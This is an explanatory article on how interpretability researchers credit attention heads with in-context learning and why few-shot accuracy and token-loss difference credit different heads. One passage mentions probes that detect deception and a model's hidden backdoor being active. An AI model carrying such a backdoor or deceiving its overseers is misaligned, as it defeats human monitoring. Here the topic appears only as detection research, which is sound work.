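# Validating interpretability claims when two measures of the same capability disagree

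## How a model component gets credit for a capability

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers typically credit part of a model with a capability, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request. Safety researchers hope to monitor or change a behaviour through the parts that produce it, so they need this credit to be accurate.

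Which component gets credit for a capability depends on how the researcher measured that capability. In-context learning, for example, is a language model's improvement on a task from material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. One common measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a handful of worked examples. Another is the token-loss difference, which compares how well a model predicts words late in a long text with how well it predicts early ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, applied both measures to twelve models while disabling components called attention heads. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on function vector heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models. Two researchers using different measures would therefore credit different heads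 with in-context learning, even if neither made a mistake in the experiment.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is better, since a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6.

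Between input and output the model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. In a transformer every token position has a running vector of activations, the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

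h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Attn is the joint output of the layer's attention heads, and h′ is the stream after that output is added. The MLP transforms each position separately. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, it computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. A head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and a common test subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Head 11.10 is head 10 of layer 11, counting from zero.

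Because the attention heads' contributions are added together, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and still run the rest of the model. If they were not added together, it would make little sense to talk about how much a single head contributes.

### From construct to sentence

To credit a component with a capability, researchers define the capability as a construct, choose a measure of it, apply an intervention or a probe, compute a score, and publish a claim based on that score.

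A construct is a property that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as in-context learning or deception. Its operationalization, or measure for short, is the procedure and score that a study uses in its place. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, takes its account of this process from the social sciences. Evaluators narrow a broad background concept to a systematized one, build instruments to measure it, apply them, and then interrogate the resulting measurements. The narrowing is easy to skip, and Yin and Steinhardt think the conflict over in-context learning arose mainly because earlier work treated several related concepts as one.

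Researchers then test the component experimentally, by ablation or activation patching. Ablation disables the component, often by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, to see what the model loses. Activation patching is more selective and uses two prompts with different answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the example prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the second and records the output. The researcher then runs the second prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that component matters for the answer.

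Either experiment yields an attribution: a claim, usually with a score, about how much one internal component contributes to a capability. Barez and colleagues define the score of a component S on a prompt x as

s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f is the model and M turns the model's output into a single number. The measure enters at M. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, subtracts in the opposite order, but its formula also starts from one scalar output that the researcher has chosen. No component has a score until somebody has picked M. The score also reflects more than the component itself. As Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out, later parts of a model can partly make up for an ablated head, and by how much varies with the input.

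A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. Probes are usually linear, so training finds a direction, meaning a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. An input scores high if its activations point in that direction. Researchers can also find a direction without training a probe, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another.

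Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a deception probe scores two deceptive answers 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, it ranks three correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Barez and colleagues cite a detector with an AUROC above 99% at telling when a model's hidden backdoor is active. That score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test for use by steering, which means adding a multiple of the detector's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has some causal influence, though the added vector may also disturb other features or work through a path that the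 model does not normally use.

The last step is to state what the component does, and this statement can easily be too strong. Hu and colleagues separate three claims that are often confused: that information is present in a model, that the model's computation uses it, and that a component plays a particular role in that computation. A good probe result supports only the first claim. Ablation and patching can show that a component makes a difference, but establishing its role takes an experiment on which rival accounts of the component predict different results.

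### One head, two correct scores

An experiment by Zhang and Nanda on GPT-2 small shows that changing the measure alone can change the claim made about a component. The model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A second prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average effect. Earlier work had already identified head 11.10 as one that makes the model less likely to give the right name.

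| Link in the chain | With probability | With logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Picking the right recipient | Picking the right recipient |
| Measure | Probability of "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Intervention | Patch head 11.10 | Patch head 11.10 |
| Score | −0.022, short of the cut-off at −0.027 | Past the cut-off |
| Sentence | Head 11.10 does not stand out | Head 11.10 works against the right name |

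Both scores are correct. Unlike logits, probabilities have a lower bound of zero. The altered prompt had already reduced the average probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and the cut-off was close to that limit.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the rank of the right answer among all tokens jumps when the answer passes a threshold and misses every other change, while the answer's logit alone gives credit to components that raise many logits at once. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it ignores a head that raises all names equally. This is useful if the capability being studied is choosing between two names, but if it includes knowing that a name belongs in that place at all, the logit difference misses part of it.

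### Two bathroom scales and a tape measure

Psychologists have faced this problem for much longer, since nobody can observe intelligence or shyness directly either. Their terms are easiest to learn from an everyday example. Suppose a doctor wants to rank twenty people by body fat and has two bathroom scales and a tape measure.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated on equivalent material. A scale has high reliability if each person who steps on it twice gets nearly the same reading both times. It could still read two kilos too heavy for everyone, and it measures weight, which is only a stand-in for body fat.

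The doctor then measures each person's waist with the tape. If the heavier people also have larger waists, the doctor has some evidence of convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct. The second scale adds much less evidence because it repeats the same procedure with another device. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which set out these terms, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat the difference between reliability and validity as one of degree. They define reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones.

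The tape also measures height, which is different from fat. If weight follows height across the twenty people as closely as it follows waist size, the doctor has no good reason to say that the scales measure fat rather than overall size. The measurements then lack discriminant validity, the separation between measures of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske insist on it because a test can fail by correlating too well with a test of something else.

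If two scales weigh people in their winter coats, their readings will agree partly because both include the coats. Agreement that comes from a shared procedure rather than a shared construct is called a method effect. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 finding by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit". Separating the trait from the method requires measuring several traits with several methods, and they designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for this purpose.

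What counts as method depends on the purpose of the study. Someone studying how warmly people dress, for example, would want the coats in the data. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider this boundary ambiguous enough that they analyse both sides of it the same way.

Trochim notes in *Convergent & Discriminant Validity* that high correlations among measures suggest a common construct but don't show which construct it is. There is no fixed rule for how high the correlations must be. A workable requirement is that measures of the same construct correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of different constructs.

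These terms apply fairly well to models. Testing few-shot accuracy on two equivalent batches of prompts repeats one measure, while few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference are two different measures. Two attribution scores that both come from ablating heads on the same prompts may agree because of something in those prompts.

### Which components, how much, or which capability

Two papers may list different heads for the same capability because they use different measures, but the lists can also differ when the measure is the same. For a single capability, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found several circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Each circuit was faithful, sparse and complete, yet they had very little structure in common. Circuits can also depend on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability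 of Language Models* (2026) applied one discovery method to different variants of the same task, and circuits from one variant often failed on another. It tested 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. So both lists may be right, either because the model has more than one way to perform the task or because the two papers used different prompts.

In other papers, the two measures agree on which components matter but differ on how much. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts about a named subject. They divided the total effect at the last token of the subject's name by the total effect at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured the effect by probability and 1.22 when they used logit difference. Both ratios put the last token ahead, but the larger one would give much more support to a claim about where the model recalls facts.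 When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead of swapping in another subject, the ratios fell to 1.74 and 0.77. The middle tokens now had the larger effect by logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about which tokens matter most.

In-context learning is a different case because the researchers define the capability differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by a narrow copying behaviour, then tried to show that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, which it measured by token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt used "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from worked examples. Both sets of results can be correct, so more careful ablation cannot settle this kind of dispute. Yin and Steinhardt instead reserve "in-context learning" for the few-shot sense and call the other quantity "token-loss difference".

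## In-context learning: two measures credit different attention heads

The dispute over in-context learning began in March 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, and they measured in-context learning by loss. They knew that other researchers used few-shot tasks, but they preferred loss because it is more general and does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They accepted that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. Their score was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, averaged over many texts. They described these positions as somewhat arbitrary, but the language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is close to the end of a 512-token context.

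### The 2022 case for induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", then at the next "Mrs" the head attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict that name. Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by giving each model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying). The tokens were random so that a head could not continue the sequence from ordinary knowledge of the language.

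They studied 34 models, most of them at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models showed no jump and formed no induction heads, which fits the theory, since an ordinary induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to copy information about the previous token. When the team altered the architecture so that induction heads needed only one layer, the jump appeared in a one-layer model too. They also ablated heads in their small models and found that almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models came from induction heads.

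They had no ablations for their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their evidence for those models was the timing, the resemblance to small models, and a few striking heads. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the test on random tokens and also followed a sentence through its French and German translations. Another worked on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a colour or a month with a fruit or an animal. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing.

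Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational. They also warned that models may learn to combine layers at that point in training, which could produce both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning at the same time. By 2025, according to Yin and Steinhardt, the prevailing view was that induction heads are the key mechanism for few-shot learning, which is a stronger claim about a different measure.

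### Function vectors

Two groups proposed a rival explanation in 2023. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) started from prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They ran a model on the examples with a dummy query in place of "Corn" and saved the activation vector at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. Then they gave the model a new query with no examples and inserted the saved vector at the same position and layer. Over 18 tasks and several models, this kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the examples had produced. Without examples or a saved vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list but the vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

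Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this kind of information to particular attention heads. For each task they averaged a head's output over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and ran the model on the shuffled prompt with that head's output replaced by its average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer y:

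S_FV(a) = p(y | shuffled prompt, output of a replaced by its task average) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

If the right answer has probability 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06. Its final score is the average over prompts and tasks. Heads with high scores are function vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task shown in the examples.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads and summed their average outputs for a task to get the task's function vector. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both comparisons cover only questions that the model could answer with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability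 the vector can restore.

The ten GPT-J heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues noticed that induction heads would do much the same, but not all of the ten showed the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens. It was therefore unclear whether the two groups of researchers had found different heads or described the same ones differently.

### Scoring and ablating heads in twelve models

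Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in twelve models for both properties. Seven are Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four are versions of GPT-2, and one is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The number of heads per model ranges from 48 in the smallest Pythia model to 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

For the induction score they built sequences of 50 random tokens r₁ to r₅₀ followed by the same 50 again, written r′₁ to r′₅₀. The score of a head a adds up the attention it places where an induction head should:

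S_I(a) = Σᵢ α(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here α(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the head's attention weight from the repeat of token i to the token that followed its first occurrence. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 1,000 sequences and divided by the total attention, which puts it between 0 and 1. They took the function vector score from Todd and colleagues.

Next they ablated the top 1 to 20% of heads on each score, replacing the heads' outputs with average outputs from the task prompts. They reached the same conclusions when they set the outputs to zero or swapped in another head's output. For a baseline, they ablated randomly chosen heads.

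To measure few-shot accuracy, they gave the model 100 prompts per task, each with ten worked examples and a query. A head chosen for its effect on certain tasks will look important on those same tasks, so they used separate tasks to score heads and to evaluate accuracy. They randomly split 37 tasks used by Todd and colleagues, such as translation, antonyms and naming capitals, into 26 for computing function vector scores and 11 for evaluation, then added eight new tasks, bringing the evaluation set to 19. An earlier passage of the paper describes the score as an average over all 37 tasks, but the two sets are separate only if the ablations used the 26-task version described in the methods section. For the token-loss difference, they used 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection.

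A head can rank high on both scores, so ablating induction heads may also remove strong function vector heads, leaving it unclear which property mattered. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations with exclusion. When they ablated induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa.

### Results by measure and by size

Without exclusion, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, though induction heads mattered more than random ones. As the ablations grew larger, the two effects became more similar. With exclusion, removing induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy in the larger models, while function vector heads remained important.

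| Outcome | Smallest models | Larger models, with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, both kinds of head have similar effects | Above 1 billion, removing induction heads does about as much harm as removing random heads; removing function vector heads does much more |
| Token-loss difference | Below 160 million, neither kind has much more effect than random heads | Above 345 million, removing induction heads lowers it more than removing function vector heads |

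As models grow, the gap between the two kinds of head widens for few-shot accuracy but narrows for the token-loss difference, where induction heads lead. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, so extending either trend to much bigger models would be risky.

The split by measure has since held up in models that another team trained. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablation with exclusion on three models with about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one began training with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of them, and one ran one block of layers twice on every input. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. When they removed larger shares of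 the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance than the ordinary one. How much induction heads matter for few-shot learning therefore depends partly on how the model was built.

Yin and Steinhardt reworded their abstract for publication at ICML, a machine learning conference. They changed the claim that few-shot "performance depends primarily on" function vector heads to the claim that few-shot learning "is driven primarily by" them. The findings are the same, but the preprint's wording is closer to what an ablation can show, which is that a score falls when the heads are removed. The published abstract also drops a phrase about the mechanism that "ultimately drives" in-context learning.

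### How much overlap chance would produce

Before comparing the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt checked that they were different. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the twelve models the two groups had no head in common, and in the other five they shared 5 to 15% of their heads. They concluded that induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct.

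Two groups of heads picked at random would also have a low percentage of overlap. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is 20 heads. Two random groups of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average (20 × 20 / 1,024), or 2% of a group. They would share no heads about 67% of the time, and three or more heads, which is at least 15% of a group, about 0.6% of the time. In a model with 384 heads, each group has only seven or eight heads, so one shared head is already an overlap of 13 or 14%, which would happen fairly often by chance.

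The zero overlaps are even weaker evidence. Four of the twelve models have 144 heads or fewer, so their top 2% is between one and three heads. One shared head would have made the overlap at least a third, well above the reported range. These four must therefore be among the seven models with no overlap. Two random groups that small would have no heads in common more than 90% of the time.

The overlap shows that the two scores don't pick out the same heads, since two good measures of one property would share most of their top group. It doesn't show that the scores are unrelated, and Yin and Steinhardt found that they are related when they checked each group's rank on the other score. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and vice versa. If the scores were unrelated, they would be near the 50th. In a model with 1,024 heads,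 the 90th to 95th percentile corresponds to a rank between about 50th and 100th.

These ranks explain why the two ablations converged without exclusion. Removing the top 2% of induction heads leaves nearly all the best function vector heads in place, but removing the top 10 or 20% takes out many of them. Because exclusion spares only the top 2%, an ablation of function vector heads "with exclusion" still removes many heads with fairly high induction scores. The result for induction heads is more secure, because few-shot accuracy held up even though the ablation probably included some moderately strong function vector heads.

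The answer also depends on what counts as induction. Yin and Steinhardt's score is high for heads that match identical tokens. Other researchers look for symbolic induction heads, which continue a pattern such as A-B-A regardless of the words in it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these heads largely coincide with function vector heads, with a correlation of 0.82, and tests the link in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on A-B-A patterns and from 11% to 89% on A-B-B patterns. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, the vector still gave 89% on A-B-B but only 65% on A-B-A, so it can replace their output fully for the first rule and partly for the second. Olsson and colleagues had also suggested that induction heads in large models match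 loosely similar items as well as identical ones. If "induction head" includes this looser matching, the 2022 hypothesis and the 2025 result are much closer than the overlap between literal induction heads and function vector heads suggests.

### Induction first, function vectors later

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training, using eight saved checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. The function vector heads kept strengthening until the end of training. Kapl and colleagues saw the same order in their own models.

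Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model acquire the more effective one. Alternatively, these heads may always have combined induction with something else, and their induction scores fell as they took on more roles. They consider this less likely because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harms in-context learning. No one has tested either explanation directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form. The first explanation also doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had a high induction score.

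Few-shot accuracy began to rise at around step 1,000, when the induction heads formed. For roughly the first tenth of training, models improved at few-shot tasks without strong function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge that induction heads may have contributed to this early rise. The function vector score may also make function vector heads seem to form later than they do. The score measures how much of the right answer's probability a head can restore, and there is little to restore if a partly trained model does poorly even with correct examples.

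### Three reasons for the earlier conclusion

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier researchers credited induction heads. They consider the choice of measure the most important. The other two are that earlier ablations did not separate the two correlated kinds of head, and that much of the detailed work used small models, in which the two kinds matter about equally.

The choice of measure explains the contrast with Olsson and colleagues well, but it can't explain every contrary result. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2025) ablated a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in a few-shot setting. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, to near the level of random guessing. Model size can't explain this result either, since both models are larger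 than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

The remaining explanation is that the heads are correlated, and Yin and Steinhardt's data support it. Their ablations also made induction heads look important for few-shot accuracy until they excluded the top function vector heads from the ablation. The difference in tasks may also contribute. Recognising an abstract pattern is closer to what an induction head does than translating a word is, so induction heads could matter more for Crosbie and Shutova's tasks even with the exclusion. Running the exclusion on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks and models would separate the two explanations.

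### What a difference between losses leaves out

The token-loss difference can mislead because it measures only the gap between two losses, not how high they are. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.5 at token 500, a difference of 0.5. If an ablation raises the losses to 3.4 and 2.9, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference is still 0.5, so the ablated heads get no credit. If the ablation raised only the early loss, to 3.4, the difference would grow to 0.9 and the damaged model would seem better at in-context learning.

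Olsson and colleagues reported something like the second case in 2022. They mention in a footnote that ablating most of the other heads in their small attention-only models increased the score. They explain that a model can predict some tokens either from ordinary knowledge or from the context. If an ablation damages the model's use of ordinary knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more.

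They also found that after the early jump the score was about 0.4 nats in nearly every model, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so subtracting the loss at token 50 removes most of it from the score. Changing the two token positions used in the score made little difference. Because the score barely distinguishes tiny models from far more capable ones, it is a poor guide to how well a model uses its prompt.

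Subtracting makes sense because any damage to a language model tends to raise its loss, and the subtraction is meant to separate the use of context from general skill at prediction. However, the first 50 tokens are context too. Ten word pairs in the question-and-answer format that Todd and colleagues used take up roughly a hundred tokens, so a model could learn much of a few-shot task before the score's baseline or soon after it.

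Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of heads and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Early in the text, but after the first few tokens, removing function vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads. The harm from removing function vector heads then levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. Removing induction heads eventually did more harm in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model removing function vector heads still did more harm, even for late tokens.

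For the ordinary model, the token-loss difference depends more on induction heads, although function vector heads matter more for the loss itself. The subtraction cancels any harm from ablation that is nearly the same at tokens 50 and 500, leaving only the harm that grows with position. The difference therefore supports the claim that induction heads help more as the amount of preceding text increases, but not that the model relies mainly on them to predict late tokens. Reporting the loss at each position alongside the difference would prevent this confusion, and it is easy to do because the code Yin and Steinhardt released saves both losses for every ablation.

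### Heads chosen by a test that resembles the outcome

The few-shot result also has a weakness in how the experiment chose the heads. A head gets a high function vector score by raising the probability of the right answer after ten examples and a query, and the few-shot test uses prompts of the same form. The induction score is instead higher for heads that attend to repeated tokens in a long sequence, and much of what the token-loss difference measures is repetition. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the early jump, and most of the changes were at tokens that occurred more than once.

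For each outcome, the heads that matter most are the ones chosen by a test similar to that outcome measure. This could be a method effect. If each score simply picks out the heads that do well on its own kind of material, that would produce the pattern Yin and Steinhardt report.

The two scores also rest on different kinds of evidence. The function vector score comes from an intervention, so every head that ranks high on it has already been shown to change the model's answers. The induction score comes from attention weights alone, and a head can attend to a token without doing anything useful with it. Olsson and colleagues required copying as well as prefix matching. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that matched prefixes but lowered the logit of the matching token, and they did not count these as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt's score would include them.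 The comparison on few-shot accuracy therefore favors the function vector heads, because they were selected for their effect on answers and the induction heads only for their attention pattern.

The held-out tasks deal with part of this. They differ from the 26 scoring tasks, so function vector heads can't owe their importance to the particular words or facts in those tasks. But the format stayed the same, with ten short pairs and a query. The tasks were also closely related, since the random split drew both sets from a collection that includes, for example, translation from English to French, German and Spanish. Four of the eight new tasks are variations on the old ones. The other four, the furthest from the scoring set, are binding tasks, which test whether a model can keep track of which things in a prompt go together. Separate results for those four would be a more demanding test than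 the average over all 19.

Todd and colleagues extracted a function vector from question-and-answer prompts about antonyms and added it while GPT-J continued ordinary sentences. For a sentence that began "When I think of the word", followed by a test word and "it usually means", the vector raised the share of continuations containing the right antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. The information these heads carry is evidently not tied to one prompt format. But adding a vector shows what it can cause, not whether the model needs it. To show that models need these heads for in-context learning in general, researchers would have to ablate them and test tasks that models learn from running text.

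Even so, the crossed results show that the induction score does not merely select unimportant heads, since removing the heads it selects lowers the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads does. The few-shot result is best read as a claim about tasks presented as short example pairs, and the evidence for those tasks is strong.

### Dividing the capability further

Few-shot accuracy itself depends on two abilities. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". A model has to learn that the answer is one of those two words, and which reviews get which word. If it learns only the first, it will be right about half the time. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, use the term task recognition for learning the set of labels and task learning for matching inputs to the right label.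 They identified separate heads for each, with distinct but complementary roles.

The figures from Todd and colleagues suggest how much the first part can contribute. GPT-J answered 5.5% of their questions correctly with no examples and 39.1% with examples whose answers had been shuffled. Shuffled examples still show what kind of answer is expected, such as a French word, but not which answer belongs to which question. The function vector score starts from such a prompt and measures only the improvement a head adds. A head that conveys the set of possible answers could therefore get a low score and still matter for few-shot accuracy.

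Heads that respond to the examples can also work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A when the sum is above 7. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the correct answer, and others suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's log-probability advantage by 0.25 nats. Removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29 nats, and removing both barely changed it. A researcher who only removed both groups together would have concluded that none of these heads mattered.

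On Wang's other family of rules, removing both groups of heads from the same model lowered the right label's average advantage by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. The average depends on the size of every shift, while accuracy changes only when a prompt's answer flips. Two ways of scoring the same few-shot prompts can therefore disagree about whether a group of heads helps or harms. These models were not good at the task even with all their heads intact. On the first family of rules, for example, the 410-million-parameter model chose correctly between two possible answers 54.6% of the time, so many of its choices must have been close enough for a small shift to flip.

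A language model that follows written instructions is using material in its prompt just as much as one that learns from examples. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* examines question answering in which the prompt supplies a relevant document. It identifies heads that process the instructions and retrieve information from the prompt, and other heads that store knowledge from training about the entities in the question. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison does not test how models follow instructions, because their few-shot prompts contain only examples and they average the token-loss difference over ordinary text.

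## Stating the claim and checking that the disagreement is real

Two explanations can look contradictory because they answer different questions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about how a neural network produced one behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) counts two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations.

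Researchers can't test a vague claim, so they start a validation by writing out each claim in full. They then check whether noise or analysis settings could have produced the disagreement.

### Writing out the claim

A claim is checkable when it specifies the component, the capability, the measure, the intervention, the prompt distribution, the model and the result that would refute it. The loose claim "function vector heads drive in-context learning" lacks several of these details. The table fills them in, using the kind of experiment that Yin and Steinhardt ran.

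| Part of the claim | Precise version |
|---|---|
| Component | The 20 heads with the highest function vector scores, leaving out any that are also in the top 20 for induction |
| Capability | Learning a task from worked examples in the prompt |
| Measure | Share of correct answers after ten examples |
| Intervention | Replace the heads' outputs with their averages over task prompts |
| Prompt distribution | Short question-and-answer pairs, from tasks that played no part in choosing the heads |
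| Model | Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters |
| Refuting result | Accuracy falls no further than it does after removing 20 random heads from the same layers |

The restated claim is: "In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, averaging out these 20 heads lowers ten-example accuracy on new word-pair tasks by more than averaging out random heads from the same layers." This version does not cover other models, long texts or written instructions, and it drops the word "drive". A researcher who has measured the token-loss difference can see that their result neither supports nor refutes it.

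The prompt distribution is easy to leave out of the claim. Lan and colleagues note that the choice of corrupted prompt can change activation patching results, and they recommend running it on several prompt distributions.

The refuting result needs a good baseline. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) ablated heads that were supposed to carry social bias in two chat models and compared the effect with that of ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The random sets gave rates of unfair answers from 64% to 100%. With only one random set, the supposed bias heads could have seemed to cause bias or to prevent it, depending on the set.

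### When one measure can replace another

Researchers often measure one outcome and draw a conclusion about another. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a formal condition for when this is legitimate. They write about changes to the way a model is trained, and they define the effect of a change a on an outcome y as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

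Here ψ is the training recipe, meaning everything about the training that researchers control. The outcome is y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it, and E is the average over random variation. A substitute outcome y′ is valid for that change and that recipe if

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ)

In words, the change must have the same causal effect on both measures. The condition applies to interpretability if a stands for ablating an attention head and ψ for a fixed model and set of prompts.

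This requires more than a correlation between the two measures. Even if few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference rise together across a hundred models, ablating a particular head could lower one without changing the other. The condition also applies to each intervention separately, so a substitute measure may work for some heads but not others. König and colleagues give the example of methods that estimate a model's benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. These estimates are unreliable for the best models, so anyone who relies on them may overlook the best one.

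The condition can't literally hold for measures in different units, such as percentage points and nats. One solution is to express each effect as a share of what the intact model gains from its context. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly without examples and 60% with them. If an ablation lowers the 60% to 45%, it removes 15 of the 50 points gained, or 30%. For this ablation, the token-loss difference would be a valid substitute for accuracy if it also fell by 30%, for example from 0.40 to 0.28 nats.

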